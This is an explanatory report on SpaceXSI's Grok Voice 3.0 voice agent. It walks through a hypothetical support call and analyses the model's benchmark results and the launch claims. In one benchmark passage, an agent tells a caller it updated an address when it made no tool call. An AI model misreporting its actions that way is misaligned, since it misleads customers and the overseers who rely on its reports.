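# Grok Voice 3.0 for customer support: call handling, response time and price

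## What SpaceXSI announced and how a voice agent handles a support call

Grok Voice 3.0 is an AI model that takes in speech and answers in speech. SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, released it on 14 October 2026 through its Voice Agent API, which developers use to connect the model to their own software and phone lines. Riley (2026) reports in *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google* that the company is pitching it to businesses that use voice agents for support and sales calls. A voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation and can carry out tasks during it, such as looking up an account or ordering a replacement. Grok Voice also runs in Tesla cars, where drivers use it to check calendars and answer email.

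SpaceXSI makes three claims in one sentence of its launch post, *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026). It says the model "sets a new record for resolving customer support calls", offers "class-leading latency at under one second" and "costs less than other frontier models". Latency is the delay before a reply begins, and frontier models are the most capable ones on the market, which here mostly means the voice models of OpenAI and Google. The claim about resolving calls needs the most care because OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 scored slightly higher on τ-Voice, a test that simulates support calls. SpaceXSI charges the same rate per minute as it did for the previous version, so the claim about cost does not refer to a price cut.

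The company has had three names in a year, and its documents use all of them. It was called xAI when SpaceX bought it in February 2026, then became SpaceXAI in July and SpaceXSI in early October.

### A call about a dead dish

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, uses Grok Voice on its own support line. In an August post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Voice is handling 15,000 Starlink calls a day at production scale* (2026), the company wrote that Grok "diagnoses hardware issues, ships replacements" for Starlink customers. 杨 (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI 发布 Grok Voice 3.0*, a Chinese report on the October launch, that a single agent can verify a customer's identity, troubleshoot hardware, issue refunds and send replacements.

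Suppose a customer calls because her dish has been offline since the night before. The example is hypothetical, but the call follows the company's developer documentation, part of which dates from July, when an earlier version of the model was current.

Her call starts on the ordinary telephone network. SpaceXSI's *SIP Phone Calls* explains that the phone carrier routes it to SpaceXSI over SIP, a standard protocol for setting up calls across the internet. SpaceXSI then notifies the business's server, which joins the call and sends the agent written instructions, a voice setting and a list of tools it may use. The agent greets the caller only after receiving these settings. If the business has to announce that it records calls, it can use a command described in xAI's *Speech to Speech API* that makes the system speak a fixed line word for word without involving the model. The business can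 also block interruptions until the line has finished.

The customer explains that the dish went dark overnight. Her voice streams to the model while she talks, and the system uses voice activity detection, which separates speech from silence, to work out when she has stopped. Once she has been quiet for a set time, the server ends her turn and the model replies. Developers can set that time from zero to ten seconds. LiveKit, which makes software for building voice agents, uses a default of 200 milliseconds in its Grok Voice plugin. That suits quick conversation, but someone reading a serial number off the dish may well pause longer between groups of digits, and the agent would cut in. A longer setting avoids this but adds the extra wait to every reply.

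Next, the agent asks for an account number to establish who is calling. The customer can say it aloud or type it on her keypad. If she types it, the system waits until she presses the hash key, starts speaking or stops typing for 2.5 seconds, and then passes the digits to the model as text. The business decides what counts as proof of identity through its instructions and database lookup, and it can also limit what the agent may disclose. In a sample exchange on xAI's *Grok Voice Agent Builder* product page, the agent declines to read out the card number on file and offers to verify the caller another way.

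Looking up the account is the first tool call: a structured request from the model to another system. The exchange has four steps:

1. The model chooses a function and fills in its details, here the account number.
2. The business's own code runs the function.
3. The code sends the result back to the model.
4. The code asks the model to continue the conversation.

With functions of this kind, the model sends a request and the business's software carries it out, whereas web searches and searches of uploaded documents run on the AI company's servers. The business can therefore write rules into its own software that hold even if a caller persuades the agent to break them. If Starlink wanted to allow one free replacement per customer per year, its order system could refuse a second request even if the agent had promised the replacement.

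Once the customer is verified, the agent calls a diagnostic tool. It may need to check both the state of the customer's dish and whether there is an outage in the area. The model can request both checks together, but the code has to return both results before telling it to continue, or it will answer using only one of them. The caller would hear silence during a lookup, so the company has the model talk while it works. According to *Introducing Grok Voice 2.0*, xAI's launch post for the previous version, the model reasons while it speaks, and its tool calls usually run before the end of the agent's first sentence. The customer might hear "let me check your dish" when the check is already under way. This is the company's account of its own production traffic, and a slow database on the business's side would still cause silence.

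The diagnostic finds no outage and no signal from the dish. The agent begins to explain how to restart it, and the customer interrupts to say she has already restarted it twice. A full-duplex system can listen while it speaks, so it can hear her, stop, and move on instead of making her sit through the instructions. xAI's product page for the API, *Grok Voice*, advertises full-duplex conversation and support for interruptions.

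The agent now offers a replacement and checks where to send it. Address errors are common in phone orders because callers mumble, spell things out and correct themselves halfway. In a demonstration from xAI's *Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0* (2026), the agent takes a corrected street address, runs it through an address lookup and reads the result back for the caller to confirm. Our customer confirms her address, the agent calls the ordering tool, and the order system returns a confirmation. The agent then tells her that a new dish is on its way. The sequence matters because the statement is true only if the ordering tool succeeded, and she can't tell from the agent's words whether it did.

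If she needs nothing else, the agent ends the call. If she disputes a charge that the agent isn't authorized to waive, it transfers her to a person. The transfer can fail. SpaceXSI's transfer command reports success only when someone at the other end has picked up, and the customer hears a dial tone until then. If the other end rejects the transfer, she stays on the line with the agent, which can keep talking. The system does not send the model the reason for the failure, so the business's own software has to read the error and pass it on. The transfer also leaves out any custom data fields the business might have used to label the call. Unless the business sends the case details another way, such as in a support ticket, the customer may have to explain everything again.

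### One model or a chain of three

The same call could run on a cascaded system, which chains three products. Speech recognition turns the customer's words into text, a language model writes an answer, and a text-to-speech program reads it aloud. A business using this design can replace any one part and inspect the text that passes between them. xAI's *Introducing the Voice Agent Builder* argues that most voice agents work this way and that every handoff between the parts adds cost, delay and new ways to fail.

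Grok Voice uses the alternative, a speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio without separate transcription and speech-synthesis products. One argument for this design is speed. The other is that a transcript loses the sound of the words. If the customer sounds exasperated when she says that she has restarted the dish twice, a plain transcript records only her words. LiveKit's *Introducing the Grok Voice Agent API in partnership with xAI* makes this second argument, saying that the single model picks up cues beyond the words and answers with matching expression. LiveKit and xAI both had a product to sell, and neither argument shows that a speech-to-speech agent will solve more customers' problems.

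In practice the two designs are not sharply distinct. xAI's July documentation includes a setting that replaces hard-to-pronounce phrases in the model's output "before text-to-speech", which suggests that the product still had some kind of text-to-speech stage. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* describes a competing model that handles the conversation itself but delegates web searches and harder reasoning to a separate frontier model, and can keep talking while it waits for the answer. This is why test results for GPT-Live-1 often name a second model alongside it. A buyer of Grok Voice can count on a single supplier and a single connection. The number of components behind that connection is harder to know from outside, and probably matters less.

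### Resolved and contained

The launch claim is about resolving calls. A call centre's resolution rate is the share of calls in which the customer's problem is solved. It is easy to confuse with the containment rate, which is the share of calls that end without reaching a person, whether or not the problem is solved.

Suppose the customer had not restarted her dish before calling. The agent tells her to unplug it, wait, and plug it back in, and she thanks it and hangs up. An hour later the dish still doesn't work. The call was contained, because she never spoke to an employee, but her problem was not resolved. If she calls back the next day and gets her replacement, the business records two contained calls for one repaired fault. If she instead gives up and cancels her subscription, the first call still counts as contained.

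Containment is popular partly because it is easy to count, since the phone system records whether it transferred a call. Measuring resolution requires evidence from after the call, such as whether the dish came back online or the customer called again within the week. The company has used both terms about Starlink. In April it reported a "resolution rate" and described it as inquiries resolved "with no human in the loop", which combines the two ideas. In July it reported a significant rise in the "support containment rate" but did not define the term. Either figure means little unless the supplier explains how it decided that a call was a success.

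### Versions and names

The product line began on 17 December 2025, when xAI opened its voice technology to outside developers. Until then, the technology had served the company's own mobile apps and Tesla cars. xAI's announcement, *Grok Voice Agent API* (2025), already advertised an average delay of less than one second before the first sound of a reply, so the "under one second" figure of October 2026 was not new for the company.

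Grok-voice-think-fast-1.0 followed on 23 April 2026. xAI built it with Starlink and presented it as suited to long support calls with many tool calls. Its main new feature was that it could reason in the background during the conversation. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the company's documentation, lists grok-voice-think-fast-2.0 on 29 July, and Sunil (2026) reported the launch a day later in *SpaceXAI launches Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0*. xAI trained this version to speak in shorter sentences and ask one question at a time.

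The company has since dropped "Think Fast" from the names, and has changed its older web pages to match.

| Date | Name at release | Name now |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2026 | grok-voice-think-fast-1.0 | Grok Voice 1.0 |
| 29 July 2026 | grok-voice-think-fast-2.0 | Grok Voice 2.0 |
| 14 October 2026 | Grok Voice 3.0 | Grok Voice 3.0 |

Anyone comparing test results from different months has to translate between the two columns. Despite its name, the older model grok-voice-fast-1.0 is not Grok Voice 1.0. The April charts show it as a separate, earlier product, and the company had marked it as deprecated by July.

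Developers can ask for a specific version of the model or use the alias grok-voice-latest, which always points to the newest one. The alias moved to 2.0 on 5 August and to 3.0 at the October launch, so agents that used it changed models without the business doing anything. The agent may get better after such a change, but the business tested its refund rules and its dish-replacement script on a different model. In its documentation, xAI recommends the alias for new projects but also advises developers to pin a specific version in production for stability.

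## Checking the claimed record on simulated support calls

SpaceXSI claims a new record for resolving support calls but does not name a test in that sentence. Of the five rows in the launch post's comparison table, only Task Success Rate is about finishing tasks, and that figure comes from calls with human participants. τ-Voice, in which software plays the customer, has no row of its own, but its result counts toward the overall index at the top of the table.

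Grok Voice 3.0 launched with results from two tests on simulated calls. 杨, whose report follows the announcement closely, gives its τ-Voice score as 71.6% and describes that as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, which Riley puts at 74.5%. 杨 also reports a score of 74% on EVA-Bench, a test of business voice agents from the software company ServiceNow, and calls it the highest accuracy. The remaining questions are whether the 2.9-point gap on τ-Voice is meaningful and whether EVA-Bench supports the claimed record instead.

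### How τ-Voice works

Sierra, a company that sells AI customer-service agents, built τ-Voice to test whether a voice agent can complete a task while a caller talks over it on a bad line. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 tasks from Sierra's earlier text-only test into spoken calls with simulated customers. The 114 retail tasks involve returns, exchanges and changes to orders, often several in one call. Another 114 concern a telecom company's plans, bills and service activations. The remaining 50 are airline tasks, in which the agent has to apply fare rules to changes and cancellations.

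For each task, the agent receives a document that sets out what the company allows, and tools for reading and changing the company's records. In the original runs, it also had instructions to ask callers to spell names, email addresses and order numbers letter by letter.

OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 plays the caller. It works from a description of what the customer wants and writes each line as someone might say it, with an occasional "um". Speech software from ElevenLabs then reads the line aloud in one of seven voices, several with strong accents. The test mixes in traffic or chatter, adds a ringing phone or a barking dog about once a minute, drops around 2% of the audio frames and compresses the rest to telephone quality. The caller also coughs, says "hold on" to someone else in the room, and interrupts.

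Ray and colleagues describe one retail call in which a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. The agent, a Google model, talks over the customer's opening sentence. Later, the customer says "Give me a moment" to somebody else, and the agent stops partway through a confirmation and replies that there is no hurry. In three minutes, the customer interrupts the agent eight times and the agent interrupts the customer five times.

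Only the outcome of the call decides whether the agent passes. When the call ends, the grading software compares the store's database with the correct end state for that task, so the order has to show the right puzzle and the account has to show the right address. If the customer needed to be told something, a language model checks that the agent said it. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau-Voice* page, both the database and the information have to be right. There is no partial credit, so an agent that handles two requests out of three fails. The score, called pass@1, is the share of tasks the agent completes on a single attempt.

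Grading the database catches failures that the caller can't hear. In one call that Ray and colleagues reviewed, the agent said it had updated the shipping address but had made no tool call.

### What the first results looked like

Voice agents were far behind text agents in early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5, working in text and with time to reason, completed 85% of the tasks. The best voice model, an xAI model from December 2025, completed 51% with clear American speech and no interruptions, and 38% when accents, noise and interruptions were added.

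Speech recognition errors explain only part of the gap between text and voice models. GPT-4.1, a text model that does not reason before it answers, scored 54%, about the same as the best voice model with clean audio. Much of the gap was therefore between models that could reason before answering and models that had to respond without a long pause.

Accents were a particular weakness for xAI's model. On the retail tasks, accented callers alone cut its score from 48% to 30%, while Google's model lost one point. But xAI's model scored higher, at 39%, when the test also added noise and interruptions. Ray and colleagues suggest that these extra factors partly compensate for the accents. With 114 tasks, chance could also produce the nine-point difference.

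Two reviewers went through 91 failed calls to find the first serious mistake in each. In tasks that voice agents failed even on a clean line, the agent was at fault in 79% of the failed calls, compared with 90% in tasks that they failed only under difficult conditions. The simulated caller caused the rest, for example by hanging up too soon, so a τ-Voice score somewhat understates what an agent can do.

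The agents' own mistakes were mostly reasoning and transcription errors, and they were worst during the identity check. Agents misheard names and email addresses even when the caller spelled them out. Sierra calls authentication the bottleneck because when it fails, nothing later in the call can succeed.

### Why version 1.0 has two scores

In April 2026, xAI announced that Grok Voice 1.0 ranked first on Sierra's τ-Voice leaderboard. A chart on xAI's Agent Builder page gives its score as 67.3%, against 43.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 35.3% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5. Sierra's blog post *𝜏-voice* also reports 67% and attributes the jump to the model's ability to reason during a call.

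Two months later, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published a score of 52.1% for the same model. The score was the highest of any model it had tested, but 15 points below the figure in xAI's marketing.

The gap is too wide to be chance, and several simple explanations fail. Artificial Analysis does not seem to run a harder test across the board, since GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 38.8% there, slightly above the 35.3% on xAI's chart. That 35.3% is exactly the average of the model's three domain scores in the original paper's noisy condition, so xAI did not quote a score from clean audio either. BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*, a summary of the June results, describes the Artificial Analysis version as covering the same number of scenarios, also with accents, background noise and packet loss.

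The caller voices are a more likely cause. Sierra keeps its official voices private and offers outsiders a script that generates equivalents. Artificial Analysis made its own set from Sierra's public descriptions, including callers with strong Bengali, Sichuanese, French and Marathi accents. If version 1.0 inherited its predecessor's trouble with accents, a different set of voices could have lowered its score much more than that of OpenAI's model. This is an inference, and a change in xAI's model or settings between April and June would also fit the numbers.

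Whatever the cause, the two series can't be compared directly. On Artificial Analysis' tests alone, Grok Voice gained almost 20 points in six months. Comparing the April figure of 67.3% with October's 71.6% would mix the two series and make the gain look like only 4.3 points.

### The scores by mid-November

Artificial Analysis now runs two versions of τ-Voice and warns that their scores are not comparable. According to its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.0 uses all 278 tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the simulated customer. Version 2.0 uses 50 tasks in each of the three domains, with the newer GPT-5.5 as the customer and only two voices. In version 2.0, Artificial Analysis also discards and reruns any call in which the simulated customer contradicts its own instructions, which removes some of the failures that the agent didn't cause. Version 2.0 also gives GPT-Live-1 extra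 instructions on when to pass work to the second model that does its reasoning.

The table below takes its scores from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* in mid-November. The leaderboard does not give a version number for τ-Voice, but the whole column probably uses τ-Voice 1.0. Grok Voice 1.0 still has the 52.1% it received in June, and some scores rest on one or two trials, whereas τ-Voice 2.0 always averages three. The standard errors were calculated for this report from each score and the number of tasks.

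| Model | τ-Voice score | Standard error of a single run |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice 1.0 | 52.1% | 3.0 points |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 56.5% | 3.0 points |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol | 59.3% | 2.9 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 68.6% | 2.8 points |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 2.7 points |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 74.5% | 2.6 points |
| Phonic 1 (High) | 79.9% | 2.4 points |

Artificial Analysis paired GPT-Live-1 with two reasoning models and lists each pairing separately. GPT-Live-1 scores 15 points higher with Astra than with Sol at a lower reasoning setting. A business comparing Grok Voice 3.0 with GPT-Live-1 needs to know which pairing it would be buying.

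### Whether 2.9 points means anything

The test's 278 tasks are a sample of the support calls that someone might have written for it. A different sample would give a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a share *p* measured on *n* tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Grok Voice 3.0 scored 71.6%, so its standard error is √(0.716 × 0.284 / 278), or 2.7 percentage points. A single run would land within that distance of the model's true rate about two times in three.

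Combining the errors in the scores for Grok Voice 3.0 and GPT-Live-1 with Astra gives an error of √(2.7² + 2.6²), or about 3.8 points, for the gap between them. This is larger than the gap itself. The 95% range for the true difference runs from a 10-point lead for GPT-Live-1 to a lead of 4 or 5 points for Grok.

Repeated trials narrow this range a little. Artificial Analysis notes that GPT-Live-1's score comes from one trial but attaches no such note to Grok Voice 3.0's score, which is presumably the usual average of three. Even if each repeat counted as completely new evidence, the combined error would fall only to about 3 points, and that assumption is generous because the tasks are the same each time.

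The calculation so far treats the two runs as unrelated, but both models faced the same tasks, which could make a small gap more convincing. Grok failed about 79 tasks and GPT-Live-1 failed about 71. That difference of eight would be strong evidence if one model passed where the other failed on no more than about 16 tasks, which would require about 67 shared failures. Two models from different companies, each somewhat random from one call to the next, are unlikely to overlap that closely.

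The result is best read as a tie, so 杨's "comparable" describes it well. By the same arithmetic, Grok's 3-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking is also too small to show that Grok is better. But the 15-point rise from Grok Voice 2.0 to 3.0 is nearly four standard errors, so the new version is better at this test than the old one.

Phonic 1, a rival speech-to-speech model, leads Grok Voice 3.0 by 8.3 points. If each score came from a single run, that lead is about 2.3 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. Phonic's result probably came after the October launch, because Artificial Analysis at the time ranked Grok first on an overall index that Phonic now leads.

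Besides sampling error, the answer keys can be wrong, which more trials won't fix. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original text version of the airline tasks, 24 of the 50 have known faults, such as incorrect answers or policies that contradict themselves. Sierra has since made many corrections to all three domains. If any faults remain, an agent that handles those tasks correctly will fail them, making differences of two or three points between models even harder to interpret.

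### EVA-Bench and the 74% accuracy score

Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard for a successful call in *EVA-Bench*. They argue that an agent can leave the database in the right state and still fail the caller, for instance by inventing a policy or reading out the wrong confirmation code. Their test has 213 scenarios in three settings: an airline's customer service, a healthcare employer's human resources desk and a company's IT support. The airline calls come from consumers, and the rest come from employees calling their own organization.

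As in τ-Voice, software plays the caller. Each scenario gives it a goal with firm limits, such as a flight that leaves before 10 p.m. and costs less than a set amount. It also gets a decision tree for responding to the agent's possible offers. Bogavelli and colleagues criticize τ-Voice for not checking whether its simulated callers behave as intended. In their own test, automated judges check every call before scoring and rerun those in which the caller strayed from its goal or its speech came out wrong. Across the four systems for which they report this figure, 12% of calls needed a rerun.

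The test then gives two separate scores. To pass on accuracy, a call has to meet three conditions:

- The database ends in exactly the right state, with no missing or extra changes.
- The agent stays faithful to the policy, the tool results and what the caller said.
- It speaks the important details correctly, such as codes, dates and amounts of money.

The experience score works the same way, with thresholds for the timing of the agent's turns, whether it moves the conversation forward, and whether its answers are short enough to follow by ear. A call that misses any one of these fails on experience, so good timing can't make up for long-winded answers.

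A failure on accuracy can therefore be serious or fairly minor for the customer. An agent fails if it cancels the wrong flight, if it rebooks the right flight but misstates the fee, or if it does everything correctly and then garbles the confirmation code. The 74% figure alone doesn't show how many of Grok Voice 3.0's failures were of each kind.

Riley also does not specify which of EVA-Bench's three statistics the 74% is. EVA-Bench runs each scenario several times. Pass@1 is the average success rate over all attempts, pass@k counts scenarios the agent gets right at least once, and pass^k counts only those it gets right every time. Among the 12 systems in the paper, the median gap between pass@k and pass^k was 44 points on accuracy. With a gap that size, an agent could succeed at least once on 80% of scenarios but every time on only 36%. Riley does not say whether the callers had accents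 and background noise either, which lowered scores considerably for some systems in the paper.

If the 74% is pass@1, which is the most natural reading, about one simulated call in four went wrong in some way. That would still be a strong result by the paper's standards, since in May Bogavelli and colleagues found no system that scored above 50% on both accuracy and experience. Riley writes that no model beat Grok Voice 3.0 on the two combined, but doesn't give the joint score or explain how it was calculated.

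EVA-Bench is the only simulated test on which "new record" fits the results at launch. The claim is defensible if SpaceXSI meant the highest accuracy on ServiceNow's scenarios, most of which are not customer support in the ordinary sense. τ-Voice is closer to what most people would mean by resolving customer support calls. Grok Voice 3.0 was in a statistical tie just below the top of that test in October and clearly behind Phonic 1 by mid-November.

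### Banking calls and exact details

Artificial Analysis has added two tests for known weaknesses in voice agents. In τ-Banking, the agent works for a fictional bank and must look up the relevant policy before acting. It gets 698 documents, several ways to search them, and 97 tasks about accounts, cards and payments. Most support desks have a knowledge base like this, whereas in τ-Voice the agent receives its policy at the start. Each τ-Banking task is run only once, so a model scoring near 50% would have a standard error of about 5 points, and small differences between models will be even less reliable than on τ-Voice.

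τ-Entity tests whether an agent can take down one detail correctly. The agent phones a customer on behalf of a clinic, a garage or a hotel to fill in a missing field on a record, which might be a name, an email address or a medication. The model decides for itself when to repeat the value or ask for a spelling. It attempts each of the 200 tasks three times: on a normal line, through heavy channel noise, and with heavy distortion of the caller's speech. The task counts only if all three answers match the record. This is a severe rule. An agent that got each answer right 90% of the time, independently, would score 73%.

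This second test would be especially informative about Grok Voice because many τ-Voice calls failed at the identity check and accents badly affected xAI's 2025 model. Artificial Analysis' main leaderboard table has no Grok score for either test or for version 2.0 of τ-Voice.

### What simulated callers leave out

A simulated caller is easier to deal with than a real one. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is more patient than real people and has a perfect memory, so it never gives up in annoyance or forgets its order number. Under version 2.0, a call can last 40 minutes and still count as a success. The caller also reads the agent's words from a transcript, so it cannot mishear them. Using a transcript probably makes little difference for now, because the reviewers of the 91 failed calls found the agents' speech intelligible every time.

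The original τ-Voice also simplifies the business's side of the call, because its tools return results instantly and a real order system may not. All of the τ-Voice tasks are in English. The accents come from speech software, so Ray and colleagues ask readers to treat the accent results as indicative. A company with many Spanish-speaking customers, or many from one region, can learn very little from these scores about how the agent would cope with them.

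The grading also doesn't check anything beyond the database. A call passes if the agent orders a replacement dish for the right customer at the right address, even when the fault was in the cable.

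## Checking the results with human test callers and the overall ranking

SpaceXSI's Task Success Rate figures come from the Speech Agent Arena, a test with human callers that Artificial Analysis opened in August 2026. The arena's results make up half of the Speech-to-Speech Index, the overall ranking that Grok Voice 3.0 led at launch.

### How the Speech Agent Arena works

The callers are paid participants whom the organizers have screened. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview*, each caller receives a card describing a situation and some goals, then calls two AI models in turn without knowing which they are. The caller must then choose the better conversation and cannot declare a tie.

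In 20 of the 35 scenarios, the caller only wants information, such as a swimming pool's Sunday hours or the price of a beginners' yoga class, and the answers are in the model's instructions. The other 15 require the model to use tools. In one, the caller orders two different pizzas and a side dish, and the total with delivery has to stay under $45.

Only one scenario is public in full. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), the rest are private to make it harder for developers to tune their models to the test. In the public scenario, the participant plays Joanne Mitchell, a new patient booking a dental check-up. Her card lists a date of birth, a phone number and a member number. She has to ask for Tuesday at 9:30 a.m., take the earliest available morning if that time is taken, and have the day and time read back.

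The model plays Alex, the receptionist at Brightwater Dental. Its instructions require it to confirm a new patient's registration before booking and never to double-book. It has separate tools for looking up the patient's record, checking free times and making the booking. It can also save the caller's details, refer a problem to a supervisor and end the call.

### What the votes measure

The votes are used to calculate an Elo rating for each model, the kind of rating used for chess players. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 is fixed at 1000. A model rated *d* points above another is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their direct comparisons.

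Grok Voice 3.0 launched with a rating of 1070, against 1048 for GPT-Live-1 with Astra. Under the rating formula, people would choose Grok about 53% of the time. An early version of Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* gave most ratings a 95% margin of error of just under 30 points either way, so a 22-point lead could easily be chance. The 59-point gain over Grok Voice 2.0 is more convincing, and means people would choose the new version over the old one about 58% of the time.

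People's preferences are a poor guide to whether the model completed the task. When the Arena opened, the most preferred model was a version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which completed only 74.6% of its tasks. The favourites tended to reply quickly and sound natural. Artificial Analysis notes that some calls sounded successful even though a necessary tool call had failed. More than half of the scenarios involve no tools, so many of the votes come from calls that required no action.

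### How a call counts as a success

Task Success Rate covers only the 15 scenarios with tools. Two language-model judges assess each call, and the Artificial Analysis methodology includes the full instructions for both judges.

The first judge reads the transcript of each call and excludes the call if the transcript is too damaged or contradictory to assess, or if the participant strayed from the task, for example by insisting on an afternoon appointment when the card allows only mornings. Small departures from the task don't matter. Joanne can change her mind within the limits on her card, or forget to ask for the time to be read back.

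If the model misheard a test caller or hung up too soon, the call normally stays in the results and counts against the model. But if the caller gives up before asking for an appointment, the call is excluded, even if the agent's behaviour put her off and a real dental practice would have lost a patient.

For the remaining calls, the second judge checks the final action, which here is the booking. The model must have used the right tool the right number of times, with details that match what the caller finally asked for. A failed attempt followed by a correct one still passes, but booking an unwanted second appointment is a failure. The judge ignores mistakes in earlier lookups unless they make the booking wrong, and it accepts a misspelled name if the caller never spelled it out and the booking still goes to the right person. The Task Success Rate is the number of successes divided by the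 total number of successes and model failures.

### Almost no change from version 2.0

SpaceXSI reports a Task Success Rate of 94.8% for Grok Voice 3.0 and 94.6% for version 2.0. GPT-Live-1 with Astra scored 87.4%, and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking scored 89.1%.

Grok Voice 3.0 is no better than Grok Voice 2.0 by this measure. On the early leaderboard, Grok Voice 2.0 scored 94.7%, with a 95% range of 91.5% to 96.8%. A range that wide implies about 285 scored calls, so a difference of 0.2 points is less than one call.

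The model's 94.8% Task Success Rate, on tasks such as ordering pizza, was the highest when it launched, so this may be the record SpaceXSI claimed. If so, the company beat its own previous model by a margin too small to measure.

The lead over GPT-Live-1 is more substantial. If both models had about 285 scored calls, the standard error of the 7.4-point gap would be about 2.4 points, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The samples may have been smaller, because a model can appear on the leaderboard after 100 calls, and that count includes calls without tools. But Artificial Analysis recalculated the Arena results in December and still found a gap of 6.5 points, so the difference is more likely to be real.

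### Why the score is 95% here and 72% on τ-Voice

Grok Voice 3.0 fails about one call in 20 in the Arena and more than one in four on τ-Voice. Several differences between the tests tend to widen this gap.

The main difference is probably the tasks. Joanne wants one appointment, and the receptionist's rules fit in two lines. A τ-Voice caller may ask for several changes to an order over a noisy line, and the agent has to get every change right.

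The grading is stricter too. τ-Voice grades the whole database, whereas the Arena's judge checks the final action and allows for harmless spelling differences.

The excluded calls account for less of the gap. In the calls that Ray and colleagues reviewed, the simulated caller caused 10% to 21% of the failures. If the same is true of Grok Voice 3.0, removing those failed calls would raise its τ-Voice score from 71.6% to between 74% and 76%, still leaving a gap of at least about 19 points.

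Results for other models show that a score on one test is a poor guide to the score on the other. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3.8 Live, without extended thinking, at 93.2% in the Arena and 30.1% on τ-Voice. It booked the appointment in almost every Arena call but failed most of the harder τ-Voice calls. Between versions 2.0 and 3.0, Grok gained 15 points on τ-Voice but almost none in the Arena, where it had little room left to improve.

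The Arena score is somewhat encouraging for a business whose callers mostly book, cancel or reorder. The call about the dead Starlink dish is more like τ-Voice, because it involves an identity check, a diagnosis and rules on replacements.

### A thousand spoken logic questions

Another quarter of the index comes from Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 recorded questions that test reasoning. Artificial Analysis adapted them from a well-known text test and had 23 synthetic voices read them aloud. There are 250 of each type:

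- **Formal fallacies:** Does a conclusion follow from the statements before it?
- **Navigation:** Does a series of steps and turns lead back to the starting point?
- **Object counting:** How many fruits, for example, are in a long list of possessions?
- **Web of lies:** If Alexis says that Leda lies, and Sal says that Alexis lies, who is telling the truth?

The model answers a spoken question aloud, and a language model marks the answer right or wrong. The test doesn't include looking up an account, following company policy or dealing with a caller who interrupts. Working out who is lying is also unlike handling a billing problem, but it does require the model to keep track of several spoken facts at once, which is useful on a support call.

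Most of the leading models now answer nearly every question correctly. Grok Voice 1.0 already scored 97.1% in June, and version 3.0 scores 98.5%. GPT-Live-1 with Astra is an exception at 90.1%. It answered 99 of the 1,000 questions wrong, compared with 15 for Grok Voice 3.0, and that gap is far too large to be chance.

GPT-Live-1's Big Bench Audio score may reflect how it divides its work more than how well it could reason on a support call. Pairing it with Sol instead of Astra changes that score by only one point, but changes its τ-Voice score by 15. This may be because the voice model answers many of the short puzzles itself instead of passing them to the stronger reasoning model.

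### Taking the index apart

The Speech-to-Speech Index is the plain average of four scores: Big Bench Audio, τ-Voice, Task Success Rate and an Arena Score based on the Elo rating. An Elo rating is not a percentage, so Artificial Analysis converts it into the share of people who would be expected to prefer the model to an imaginary one rated 800:

Arena Score = 100 / (1 + 10^((800 − Elo) / 400))

Grok Voice 3.0's rating of 1070 converts to an index score of 82.6. The index uses the rating a model had when it first qualified for publication, so later votes don't normally change that score.

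The table combines SpaceXSI's launch figures with the τ-Voice scores and the Elo ratings, which are converted using the formula. The averages match the published index to within a tenth of a point.

| Component | Grok Voice 3.0 | Grok Voice 2.0 | GPT-Live-1 with Astra | Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | 98.5 | 97.2 | 90.1 | 97.7 |
| τ-Voice | 71.6 | 56.5 | 74.5 | 68.6 |
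| Arena Score | 82.6 | 77.1 | 80.7 | 74.9 |
| Task Success Rate | 94.8 | 94.6 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| **Published index** | **86.9** | **81.3** | **83.2** | **82.6** |

Each component makes up a quarter of the index, so a four-point difference in any row moves the index by one point. Dividing the differences by four shows how much each component contributed to Grok's gains and leads. The columns below don't add up exactly because of rounding.

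| Component | Rise from Grok Voice 2.0 to 3.0 | Grok Voice 3.0's lead over GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | +0.3 | +2.1 |
| τ-Voice | +3.8 | −0.7 |
| Arena Score | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| Task Success Rate | less than +0.1 | +1.9 |
| **Published difference** | **+5.6** | **+3.7** |

About two-thirds of the improvement over version 2.0 comes from τ-Voice, and most of the rest comes from callers preferring the new version. The model improved most on the harder support calls, which is good news for businesses that already use Grok Voice.

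By contrast, more than half of Grok Voice 3.0's lead over GPT-Live-1 comes from logic questions, and nearly all the rest comes from the simpler Arena tasks. GPT-Live-1 was slightly ahead on τ-Voice.

Without the logic questions, Grok would still have placed first at launch, about two points ahead of GPT-Live-1. Dropping any one of the four components leaves Grok ahead of the other three models in the table. It would also have led them under the index's original formula from June, which Artificial Analysis based on Big Bench Audio, τ-Voice and Full Duplex Bench, a test of how models handle pauses and interruptions.

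### Phonic overtakes Grok

Grok held first place for about a month at most. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis listed Phonic 1 (High) at 87.1 and Grok Voice 3.0 at 86.9. That 0.2-point gap doesn't show which model is better overall, because sampling error in τ-Voice alone can move a model's index by more than half a point.

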